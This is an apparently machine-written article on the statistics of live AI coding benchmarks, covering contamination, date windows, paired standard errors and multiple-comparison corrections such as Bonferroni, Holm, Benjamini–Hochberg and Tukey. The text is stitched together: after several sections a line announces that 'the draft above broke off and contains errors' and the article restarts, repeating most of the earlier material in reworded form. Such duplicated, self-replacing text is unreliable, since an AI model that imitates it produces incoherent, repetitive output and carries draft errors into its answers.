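# Multiple comparisons and the choice of date window in claims from live AI benchmarks

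## Live benchmarks and the errors a score comparison can make

A benchmark for a language model is a set of questions with a marking scheme, and the model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. Most benchmarks are public, and developers train their models on text gathered from the web. A question and answer that appear online in March can therefore end up in the training data of a model built in June, and the model may then answer from memory. The presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data is called contamination. Developers search their data for copies of test items and delete them, but the search can miss lightly reworded copies.

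A live benchmark adds new dated items over time, so that evaluators can score each model on items dated after its training cutoff. The training cutoff is the date of the newest material in the model's training data.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a live benchmark of programming ability. It automatically collects problems from three programming contest websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records the contest date of each. A model writes ten programs for each problem, and its score is the fraction of these programs that pass all the hidden tests. To score a new model, the evaluator keeps only the problems released after the model's cutoff. If the developer has not published a cutoff, the evaluator uses the model's release date instead.

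A live benchmark's window is the range of dates whose items count towards a reported score. Someone has to choose this window, and because models have different training cutoffs, one that is clean for an old model may be contaminated for a newer one. Jain and colleagues dropped problems from before September 2023 from their main comparisons because DeepSeek's coding models appeared to have been trained on the older problems. They also built an interface that lets readers change the window. Without a choice of dates, a live benchmark would offer no protection against contamination.

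Clean items are also scarcer than the size of a benchmark suggests. *CurveShift* (2026) kept only those LiveCodeBench results in which the problem was newer than the model's release, which left about 15% of the model–problem results across 39 models. Any given release has fewer clean items for newer models. NVIDIA's documentation gives 400 problems for the first LiveCodeBench release and 1,055 for the sixth, which ends in April 2025. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the sixth was still the latest public release on 10 July 2026. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) lists a cutoff of August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and December 2025 for GPT-5.5, so the sixth release has no clean window for either model. Even a problem dated after a model's cutoff may not be clean, because a model provider may have private access to material before its public date, as *Engineering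 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

### How much a score can wobble

Even a perfectly clean window holds only some of the problems that the contests might have set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The quantity of interest is the model's average on the whole pool, and the observed score is an estimate of it. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's miss. For a model that gets a share p of n independent questions right, with one attempt at each, it is

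SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Jain and colleagues plot several models' results in two-month windows of about 40 LeetCode problems. They use the plot to look for contamination, and pool months and platforms when they rank models. At 50% accuracy on 40 problems, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.25/40) = 0.079, or about 8 points. Real results vary by a similar amount. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 40 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and the scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across draws.

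Suppose model A solves 22 of the 40 problems and model B solves 18, a gap of 10 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 8 points. If we treat the scores as separate measurements, the standard error of the gap is √(8² + 8²), or about 11 points, which is larger than the gap itself.

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two models are equally good on the kind of item tested. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a gap at least as large as the observed one. In the example it is about 0.37. The tester sets a threshold beforehand, called the significance level and usually 0.05, and declares a difference only when the p-value falls below it. Declaring a difference between equally good models is a false positive, and the significance level is the false positive rate that the tester accepts in a single test. A 95% confidence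 interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, and intervals calculated this way should contain the true gap in 95% of repetitions. In the example the interval runs from −12 to +32 points. It includes zero, which is equivalent to a p-value above 0.05.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For a true 10-point gap in this 40-problem window, power is about 15%, so an evaluator who detects no difference has learned very little about whether one exists.

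Pairing is the cheapest improvement. The two models attempted the same problems, and an easy problem tends to be easy for both, so much of the luck in the draw cancels out when one subtracts item by item. The paired difference on item i is dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, one model's score minus the other's, and the standard error of its mean is

SE = √( Var(d) / n )

where Var(d) is the variance of the differences across items. Only the problems on which the models disagree move the result. Say there are ten of these, of which A alone solves seven and B alone solves three. The standard error of the gap falls from 11 points to about 8, and the p-value to about 0.2. That is better, though still weak evidence.

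*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models in pairs across many benchmarks and found a rule of thumb that matches this case: the paired standard error of a gap is roughly the standard error of one model's score. The gain from pairing varies, however. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six small models on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing reduced the standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the same number of comparisons, 5 of 15, reached significance either way.

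A longer window helps more, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. An earlier version of *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) counts 349 problems between September 2023 and May 2024. The table applies the formulas to three windows, for models near 50% accuracy that disagree on a quarter of the problems.

| Window | Problems | Standard error of one score | Gap needed for p < 0.05, unpaired | Gap needed, paired | Power to detect a true 10-point gap, paired |
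|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months, LeetCode only | 40 | 7.9 points | 21.9 points | 15.5 points | 24% |
| September 2023 to May 2024 | 349 | 2.7 points | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 96% |
| May 2023 to April 2025 | 1,055 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points | 3.0 points | over 99% |

The same 10-point gap that meant little over two months would be strong evidence over nine. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, if the paired differences have a variance of 1/9. A longer window supplies more questions, but it can also include older ones that the models may have seen in training. The 1,055-problem window has the smallest error, but it starts in May 2023, before the training cutoff of almost any model a reader would now want to compare.

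Averaging over repeated attempts at each question reduces the noise without changing the date window. Part of the error comes from which questions the test includes, and part from the model answering the same question differently on different tries. Averaging reduces only the second part. By Miller's decomposition, ten attempts at each problem would cut the 8-point standard error to 5 points if the model's chances of solving the problems were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Extra attempts would not reduce the error at all if the model always solved or always failed any given problem. For HumanEval, an older set of 164 programming problems, Wang's figures put the gap needed for significance at 50% accuracy at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

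One reason these standard errors are too optimistic is that their formulas rely on an approximation that holds for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that nominal 95% intervals for a single score contained the true score only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which still gives sensible results when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. In the example above, an exact calculation on the ten disputed problems gives a p-value of 0.34, compared with 0.2 from the approximation.

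Related items can also make a score less precise. When Qiu drew the 40 software tasks from only two code repositories, the standard deviation rose from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. Contest problems arrive in batches, so 40 of them may provide less information than 40 independent ones.

### Three claims

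People use live benchmarks to support several claims, but the arithmetic so far directly fits only "A beats B", a single paired comparison on a date window later than both models' training cutoffs. "A is the best" compares A with every rival, and whoever makes the claim has usually picked A because it scored highest. Each extra comparison adds another chance of error, which raises the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the comparisons.

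"A has improved since last time" can mean two things. If the evaluator runs the old and new versions of A on the same recent items, it is an ordinary paired comparison. Often, though, it means that this quarter's score is higher than last quarter's, and the scores can't be paired because the items differ. Wang compares this to one student scoring 50% on this year's exam and another scoring 60% on last year's, which may have been easier. With 40 problems in each quarter, a change of less than about 22 points would not reach significance even if the two sets were equally hard. Running the new version on last quarter's items restores the pairing, but if its training cutoff is later than those items, it may have trained on them.

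### Why scores differ between windows

A model's score changes from window to window for three reasons: sampling noise, changes in item difficulty, and contamination. The standard error measures the sampling noise. Adding more items doesn't remove the effects of difficulty or contamination, but only gives a more precise estimate of their combined effect.

A live benchmark's difficulty can change by design. The maintainers of *LiveBench* add questions monthly and release harder versions of its tasks over time so that the test can still separate improving models. Difficulty can also drift. The counts that Jain and colleagues give for LiveCodeBench imply that 22% of the problems from May to August 2023 were labelled "hard", compared with 25% of those from September 2023 to May 2024. The platforms differ more, with 18% of LeetCode problems and 29% of AtCoder problems labelled hard, so a change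 in the mix of platforms between date windows can also change the difficulty.

Contamination can have a much larger effect. One DeepSeek model solved around 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released it. GPT-4o's results also fell on problems published after its own cutoff that autumn. Jain and colleagues saw no such drop on AtCoder problems, so pooling problems from the two sites would have blurred the effect.

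A fall in scores at the cutoff may not measure the size of the contamination. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a newer set of tasks is also a different set of tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1 had a hit rate of 74.4% on time periods that its training data might cover and 72.8% on later ones, with a 95% interval for the gap from −5.3 to +8.5 points. The study does not treat even that interval as a limit on contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in the difficulty of the topics.

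Zhang and Stadie show that scores can fall on later questions without contamination. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half. A model has more information about the world near its cutoff, so later questions are harder. This effect probably matters less for programming puzzles than for news.

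Comparison with other models can separate the two causes better. On LiveCodeBench, Zhang and Stadie measured a model's lead over a baseline group with 2025 cutoffs, just before and just after a given date. If the problems had become harder for everyone, the baseline models would have scored lower too. At their own cutoffs, GPT-4o's lead shrank by 9.0 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5, with no significant change at the other dates tested. I find it hard to explain that pattern by difficulty alone.

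The draft above broke off and contains errors; this complete version replaces it.

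## Live benchmarks and the errors a score comparison can make

A benchmark for a language model is a set of questions with a marking scheme, and the model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. Most benchmarks are public, and developers train their models on text gathered from the web. A question that appears online in March can therefore be in the training data of a model built in June, along with its answer, and the model may then answer it correctly from memory. The presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data is called contamination. Developers search their data for copies of test items and delete them, but they can miss a lightly reworded copy.

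A live benchmark adds new dated items over time so that evaluators can score a model on items newer than its training data. Each model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, determines which items are new enough.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests programming ability with problems collected automatically from three programming contest websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records the contest date of each. A model writes ten programs for each problem, and its score is the fraction that pass all the hidden tests. The evaluator uses only problems released after the model's training cutoff. If the developer has not published a cutoff, the evaluator uses the model's release date instead.

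Someone has to choose the window, which is the range of dates whose items count towards a reported score. Models have different training cutoffs, so a window that is clean for an old model may be contaminated for a newer one. Jain and colleagues excluded problems from before September 2023 from their main comparisons because DeepSeek's coding models appeared to have seen them. They also built an interface that lets readers change the window. Without a choice of dates, a live benchmark would offer no protection against contamination.

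A live benchmark also has fewer clean items than its size suggests. *CurveShift* (2026) reports that when LiveCodeBench results were restricted to problems newer than the model's release, about 15% of the model–problem results remained, across 39 models. Fewer items are clean for models with later cutoffs. NVIDIA's documentation lists 400 problems in the first LiveCodeBench release and 1,055 in the sixth, which ends in April 2025. The sixth was still the latest public release on 10 July 2026, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) lists a cutoff of August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and December 2025 for GPT-5.5, so that release has no clean window for either model. Even a date after the cutoff does not guarantee that an item is clean, because a model provider may have private access to material before it becomes public, as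 *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

### How much a score can wobble

Even a perfectly clean window holds only some of the problems that the contests might have set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The quantity of interest is the model's average on the whole pool, and the observed score is an estimate of it. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's miss. For a model that gets a share p of n independent questions right, with one attempt at each, it is

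SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Jain and colleagues plot several models' results in two-month windows of about 40 LeetCode problems each. They use the plot to look for contamination, and pool months and platforms when they rank models. At 50% accuracy on 40 problems, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.25/40) = 0.079, or about 8 points. Real results vary by a similar amount. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 40 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and found that scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across draws.

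Suppose model A solves 22 of the 40 problems and model B solves 18, a gap of 10 points. If we treat the two scores as independent measurements, each with a standard error of about 8 points, the standard error of the gap is √(8² + 8²), or about 11 points, which is larger than the gap itself.

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two models are equally good on the kind of item tested. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. In this example it is about 0.37. The tester declares a difference only if the p-value falls below a threshold set beforehand, usually 0.05, called the significance level. A false positive is a declared difference between models that are in fact equally good, and the significance level is the rate of false positives that the tester accepts in a single test. A 95% confidence interval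 extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, and intervals calculated this way should contain the true gap in 95% of repetitions. Here the interval runs from −12 to +32 points. It includes zero, which is equivalent to a p-value above 0.05.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For a true 10-point gap in this 40-problem window, it is about 15%, so an evaluator who detects no difference has learned very little about whether one exists.

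Pairing is the cheapest improvement. The two models attempted the same problems, and an easy problem tends to be easy for both, so much of the luck in the draw cancels out when one subtracts item by item. The paired difference on item i is dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, one model's score minus the other's, and the standard error of its mean is

SE = √( Var(d) / n )

where Var(d) is the variance of the differences across items. Only the problems on which the models disagree move the result. Say there are ten of these, of which A alone solves seven and B alone solves three. The standard error of the gap falls from 11 points to about 8, and the p-value to about 0.2. That is better, though still weak evidence.

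Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in pairs across many benchmarks and found, as a rule of thumb, that the paired standard error of a gap is roughly the standard error of one model's score, which matches this case. The gain from pairing varies, however. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six small models on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing reduced the standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the number of significant comparisons stayed at 5 of 15.

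A longer window helps more, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. An earlier version of *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) counts 349 problems between September 2023 and May 2024. The table applies the formulas to three windows, for models near 50% accuracy that disagree on a quarter of the problems.

| Window | Problems | Standard error of one score | Gap needed for p < 0.05, unpaired | Gap needed, paired | Power to detect a true 10-point gap, paired |
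|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months, LeetCode only | 40 | 7.9 points | 21.9 points | 15.5 points | 24% |
| September 2023 to May 2024 | 349 | 2.7 points | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 96% |
| May 2023 to April 2025 | 1,055 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points | 3.0 points | over 99% |

The 10-point gap that was weak evidence over two months would be strong evidence over nine months. Small gaps require many questions. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions if the paired differences have a variance of 1/9. A longer window reduces the error but can include more problems that may have appeared in a model's training data. The 1,055-problem window has the smallest error, but it starts in May 2023, before the training cutoff of almost any model that a reader would now want to compare.

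Averaging over repeated attempts at each question reduces the noise in a score without changing the date window. It reduces only the variation between a model's attempts at the same question, not the error that comes from which questions the test happens to include. If the problems ranged evenly from impossible to trivial for the model, ten attempts at each would cut the 8-point standard error to 5. If the model always solved or always failed a given problem, extra attempts would not reduce the error at all. For HumanEval, an older set of 164 programming problems, Wang reports that the gap needed for significance at 50% accuracy is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

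The formulas can also understate uncertainty because they rely on a large-sample approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which remains sensible when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. In the example above, an exact calculation on the ten disputed problems gives a p-value of 0.34, compared with 0.2 from the approximation.

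Related items add to the uncertainty. When Qiu drew the 40 software tasks from only two code repositories, the standard deviation rose from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. Contest problems arrive in batches, so 40 of them may provide less information than 40 independent ones.

### Three claims

Of the three claims that people use live benchmarks to support, the arithmetic so far directly fits only "A beats B", which is a single paired comparison on a date window later than both models' training cutoffs. "A is the best" compares A with every rival, and people usually choose A for this claim because it scored highest. Each extra comparison adds another chance of error, which raises the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the comparisons.

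"A has improved since last time" can mean two things. It can mean that the new version of A beat the old one on the same recent items, which is an ordinary paired comparison. Often, though, it means that A scored higher this quarter than last quarter, on different items, so the results cannot be paired. Wang compares this to scoring 50% on this year's exam and 60% on last year's, when last year's exam may have been easier. With 40 problems in each quarter, a change of less than about 22 points would not be significant even if the two sets were equally hard. Running the new version on last quarter's items restores the pairing, but those items may have been released before its training cutoff.

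### Why scores differ between windows

A model's score changes from window to window because of sampling noise, changes in item difficulty, and contamination. The standard error measures only the sampling noise. Using more items gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of the other two, but does not remove either.

A live benchmark's difficulty can change by design. The maintainers of *LiveBench*, which adds questions monthly, release harder versions of its tasks over time so that the test can still separate improving models. Difficulty can also drift. The counts that Jain and colleagues give for LiveCodeBench imply a small shift, with 22% of the problems from May to August 2023 labeled "hard", against 25% of those from September 2023 to May 2024. The platforms differ by more, with 18% of LeetCode problems and 29% of AtCoder problems labeled hard, so a change in the mix of platforms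 can change a window's difficulty.

Contamination can change scores far more. One DeepSeek model solved around 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from that September, and GPT-4o's results fell after its cutoff that autumn. Jain and colleagues saw no such drop on AtCoder problems, so a window that mixed the two sites would have made the effect harder to see.

A fall in scores at the cutoff does not necessarily measure the size of the contamination. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) states the basic objection that a newer set of tasks is also a different set of tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), for example, GPT-4.1 had a hit rate of 74.4% on time periods that its training data might cover and 72.8% on later ones. The 95% interval for the gap ran from −5.3 to +8.5 points. The paper does not treat even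 that interval as a limit on contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in the difficulty of the topics.

Scores can fall on later questions even without contamination. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half. A model's training data is more informative about the world near its cutoff, so later questions are harder. This probably matters less for programming puzzles than for news.

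Comparing a model with others helps separate contamination from changes in problem difficulty. On LiveCodeBench, Zhang and Stadie measured a model's lead over a baseline group of models with 2025 training cutoffs, in the 160 days before and after a given date. If the problems had become harder for every model, the baseline models' scores would have fallen too. GPT-4o's lead shrank by 9.0 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at their own cutoffs, with no significant change at the other dates. Harder problems alone are unlikely to explain this pattern.

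A flat score across date windows does not rule out that a model saw the older problems in training. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a model reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a drop after their training cutoffs on the original wording, but showed no clear drop on the reworded versions, even though the underlying problems were just as old.

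Some evidence suggests that contamination distorts scores less than it used to. *BenchChecker* (2026) compares results on SWE-bench Verified before and after removing suspect items, and reports a discrepancy of 42.5% for models from 2023 and 5.2% for models from 2025. Those figures depend on assumptions about cutoffs and which fixes stayed in the public code. If they are roughly right, the effect for a recent model would be hard to detect in a 40-problem window because sampling noise would be larger.

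## Comparing many models at once

A leaderboard that ranks K models compares K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Four models give 6 pairs, nine give 36 and twenty give 190. Suppose all the models are equally good and an evaluator tests every pair at significance level a. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − a. If the m tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be

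1 − (1 − a)^m

Six independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 26.5% chance of producing at least one false positive. Such figures, which textbooks often quote, are too high for a leaderboard because its tests share models. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs without correction. At least one false positive appeared in 19.2% of the 2,000 runs. If model A gets questions that suit it, it gains on B, C and D together, so false positives tend to occur in the same run. The average is still 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 false positives per run, so a run with at least one has about one and a half on average.

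The table compares the independence formula with the exact probability for equally good models whose scores are equally noisy. The exact probability comes from the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest of K scores.

| Equally good models | Pairs | At least one false positive, if tests were independent | At least one false positive, allowing for shared models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 26% | 20% |
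| 6 | 15 | 54% | 37% |
| 9 | 36 | 84% | 57% |
| 12 | 66 | 97% | 72% |
| 20 | 190 | over 99.9% | 92% |

OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means* gives a similar chance of at least one false positive, about 70%, for twelve equal means. Because the pairs share models, the chance is lower than it would be for independent tests, but an evaluator who tests every pair of nine equal models will still report a difference more often than not.

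### Two error rates

The family is the set of comparisons over which the evaluator counts errors. Let R be the number of differences the evaluator declares within the family, and V the number of those that are false. The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a more lenient measure, the false discovery rate, which is the expected value of V/R, with V/R set to zero when R is zero. If all the models perform equally well, every declared difference is false and the two rates are equal. If some differences are real, the false discovery rate is usually lower.

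The family-wise rate is suited to conclusions that a single error would invalidate, such as a complete ranking of nine models. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of testing several new treatments against a standard one, when a doctor will choose a single treatment from the winners. The false discovery rate is suited to screening. A team with 200 fine-tuned variants of a model may want to know which deserve a second look, and it can tolerate two false positives among the forty it selects.

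A false discovery rate of 5% applies to the list as a whole, not to each entry on it. The obvious differences contribute almost no errors, so most of the errors are among the close calls, which are usually the comparisons that leaderboard readers care about.

### Four corrections on one list

Suppose four models score 60.0%, 56.0%, 54.9% and 50.5% on the same 625 problems, and every paired gap has a standard error of 2 points. Without correction, five of the six gaps are significant. The table lists the pairs from smallest to largest p-value and gives the threshold for each under three methods.

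| Pair | Gap | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 9.5 points | 0.000002 | 0.0083, pass | 0.0083, pass | 0.0083, pass |
| B and D | 5.5 points | 0.006 | 0.0083, pass | 0.0100, pass | 0.0167, pass |
| A and C | 5.1 points | 0.011 | 0.0083, fail | 0.0125, pass | 0.0250, pass |
| C and D | 4.4 points | 0.028 | 0.0083, fail | 0.0167, fail | 0.0333, pass |
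| A and B | 4.0 points | 0.046 | 0.0083, fail | not reached, fail | 0.0417, fail |
| B and C | 1.1 points | 0.58 | 0.0083, fail | not reached, fail | 0.0500, fail |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so here a difference is significant only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If m₀ of the m pairs are truly equal, the family-wise error rate is therefore at most m₀ × 0.05/m, which is at most 0.05. This holds even if the tests are correlated. In the simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the correction reduced the rate from 19.2% to 4.2%.

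*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) describes a method that can detect more differences with the same protection. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here the pair A and C passes at the third step, and the pair C and D fails at the fourth. The protection holds because all m₀ truly equal pairs are still on the list when the evaluator reaches the first of them. The threshold is therefore at most 0.05/m₀, and Bonferroni's argument applies to those m₀ pairs.

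In Holm's example of ten tests, four have very large effects, four have none and two have moderate effects. Holm's procedure detects both moderate effects 56.5% of the time, compared with 43.9% for Bonferroni. Holm concluded that the new procedure should replace Bonferroni for testing, which seems right. But it does not give narrower confidence intervals, so it doesn't help an evaluator who wants a corrected interval for every gap.

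The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The evaluator compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with 0.05 × i/m, working from the largest p-value down. The first p-value to meet its threshold passes, along with every smaller one. In the example, 0.58 and 0.046 fail and 0.028 meets its threshold of 0.0333, so four pairs pass. The 1995 proof assumes that the tests are independent, but comparisons that share a model are not. Statisticians later extended the guarantee to certain kinds of dependence.

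The choice of error rate can determine whether any result is significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tested whether 16 models' scores on one of its measures correlate with their scores on six existing benchmarks. Three of the six correlations were significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, but none were under Holm.

A further weakness of Benjamini–Hochberg on leaderboards is that adding other models can change whether A and B are declared different. If the example gains ten old models, all far apart from each other and from the original four, the family grows from 6 pairs to 91, and the 85 new pairs all pass easily. The threshold for A and B rises from 0.0417 to 0.0495, so their p-value of 0.046 now passes without any new data on A or B. The false discovery rate is still below 5%, because one error among 90 declared differences is a small share. Under Holm, the threshold for A and B would be 0.025 in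 either family.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all 36 pairs of nine models and found significant differences in 34. The other two pairs were neighbors in the ranking, with gaps of 1.2 and 1.9 points. Three more pairs of neighbors, with gaps of 3.7 to 3.8 points, passed only narrowly. The threshold for the largest p-value of the three was about 0.047. It would have been 0.017 under the stricter Holm correction, so a reader who prefers Holm might not accept all three differences.

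Tukey's test uses the correlation that Bonferroni ignores. It is based on how large the gap between the best and worst of K equal models would be by luck alone. If that gap stays below a limit, every other gap does too, so one limit covers all the pairs. The evaluator estimates the noise that remains after allowing for question difficulty, and takes the limit from a published distribution called the studentized range. For four models and many questions, the limit is 2.57 standard errors of a gap, compared with 2.64 for Bonferroni. In the example it is 5.14 points, so the 5.1-point gap between A and C falls just short. Two pairs therefore pass Tukey's test here, and three pass Holm's procedure. With other scores, more pairs could pass Tukey's test than Holm's procedure.

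Many textbooks put an overall test before the pairwise ones. The usual choice is an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between the models' average scores with the leftover noise. Its null hypothesis is that all K models are equally good. Mandujano Reyes found a false positive rate of 5.2% for this test in the simulation and recommends running it before making any pairwise claim.

Uncorrected pairwise tests can produce too many false positives even when they are run only after a significant overall test. UQ Pressbooks' *Multiple Comparisons* cites a 1986 result by Hayter that this two-step routine can have a family-wise error rate of about 29% with six groups. The worst case is five equal models and one much weaker one. The weak model makes the overall test significant almost every time, and the evaluator then runs ten uncorrected comparisons among the five equal models.

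OnlineStatBook points out that Tukey's test does not need a preliminary overall test. *The Tukey HSD is not a Post Hoc Test* adds that either test can be significant without the other, and that an evaluator who chooses Tukey's test only after looking at the averages loses some of its protection against false positives. Few readers need the overall test, since nobody doubts that some models on a leaderboard are better than others.

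All these procedures can give results that look contradictory. Under Holm, A beats C, but the evidence does not show a difference between A and B or between B and C. OnlineStatBook explains that a nonsignificant gap shows only a lack of convincing evidence for a difference. A leaderboard that treats every such gap as a tie would have A level with B, B level with C, and A ahead of C.

### Six models on 1,497 questions

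Mandujano Reyes also applied the corrections to the six small models from the previous section. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, and the models' accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 5 pairs that differed significantly before correction, 3 still did under either Bonferroni or Holm. This test had more questions than all of LiveCodeBench's sixth release, but 12 of the 15 pairs showed no significant difference after correction.

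One of the three differences that remained significant after correction, between the first and fifth AI models in the ranking, depends on the choice of statistical model. When Mandujano Reyes switched to another reasonable one, the p-value was 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. A reader should therefore treat that comparison as undecided.

Multiplicity corrections also don't account for related questions, such as several problems from one contest. They apply a stricter threshold to the existing p-values. If the standard error doesn't account for clusters of related questions, every p-value is too small even before the correction. In a second simulation, with 250 clusters of related questions, Mandujano Reyes found that the correct standard error of a single score was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the usual one, depending on the size of the clusters and how closely related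 their questions were.

Treating related questions as independent can cancel out the benefit of the correction. With six pairs of models, the Bonferroni target is a false positive rate of 0.8% for each test. If the true standard error of the gaps were 1.4 times the calculated one, the actual rate would be about 6%, higher than the 5% for an uncorrected test on independent questions. At 2.1 times, it would be about 21%. Comparing models on the same questions may cancel some of what related questions have in common, so the error could be smaller for gaps than for single scores.

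The remedy is to fix the standard error first and correct for multiplicity afterwards. With dᵢ as the paired difference on item i and d̄ as the average difference, the clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of ( Σ over items in the cluster of (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

The inner sum adds the deviations within one contest before squaring. If A does unusually well on all the problems from a contest, those deviations add up rather than cancel, and the standard error grows. If every cluster has one item, the formula reduces to the ordinary paired one. The formula needs a good number of clusters, so it cannot give a reliable standard error for a window with only a handful of contests.

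### Which comparisons belong in the family

In the four-model example, the gap between A and B has a p-value of 0.046. This is significant if it is the only comparison, but not under any of the methods above when all six pairs are compared. If the family includes only A's comparisons with the other three models, Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and all three gaps are significant. This smaller family is legitimate if the evaluator chose A before seeing any scores. Choosing the top model after seeing the scores creates a separate problem.

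The paper on *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, argues for the widest of these choices (Chandrahas, 2026). It reanalyzes the scores of nine models on MMLU, an older test with 14,042 questions. The paper highlights the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking but applies Holm's correction across all 36 pairs, because it argues that an analyst should account for every comparison performed, including unreported ones. Three of the eight gaps, of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, were not significant, each with a corrected p-value of 0.065.

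Correcting for all 36 pairs instead of just the eight neighboring ones did not change that result. The three failures almost certainly had the three largest p-values, and Holm's method multiplies the third-largest p-value by 3, the second-largest by 2 and the largest by 1, however long the list is.

The lack of pairing may well have mattered more. Chandrahas had only the published averages, so he could not match the models' answers question by question. The ordinary formula for two independent scores gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for the three gaps. A paired test would probably give smaller p-values, so Chandrahas describes three as the maximum number of neighboring gaps that could fail.

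Restricting the family to neighbors in the ranking reduces it from 36 tests to 8. These tests can be chosen only after the scores arrive, which is normally a warning sign, but here the choice works against finding differences because neighbors have the smallest gaps. The main limitation is that the eight tests cover only claims about neighbors, so they do not support a claim that the first model beats the third.

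A shortlist of the leading models is riskier. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) compares eight systems, mainly to examine how seven of them differ from the base model. It still corrects over all 28 pairs, because the results would determine which systems made a shortlist. The paper acknowledges that this is more conservative than a preplanned comparison of finalists.

The hardest case is a claim about one named pair of models. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) describes a drug trial that measured ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, and a Bonferroni correction raised it to 0.07. Suppose the researchers pass the data on that one characteristic to a second group with no interest in the other nine. The second group runs a single test and finds a significant effect. It seems reasonable for the second group not to correct,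 unless the first group approached it because of the result. The same could happen if a developer compared its model with eight rivals and a journalist wrote about the one it had beaten.

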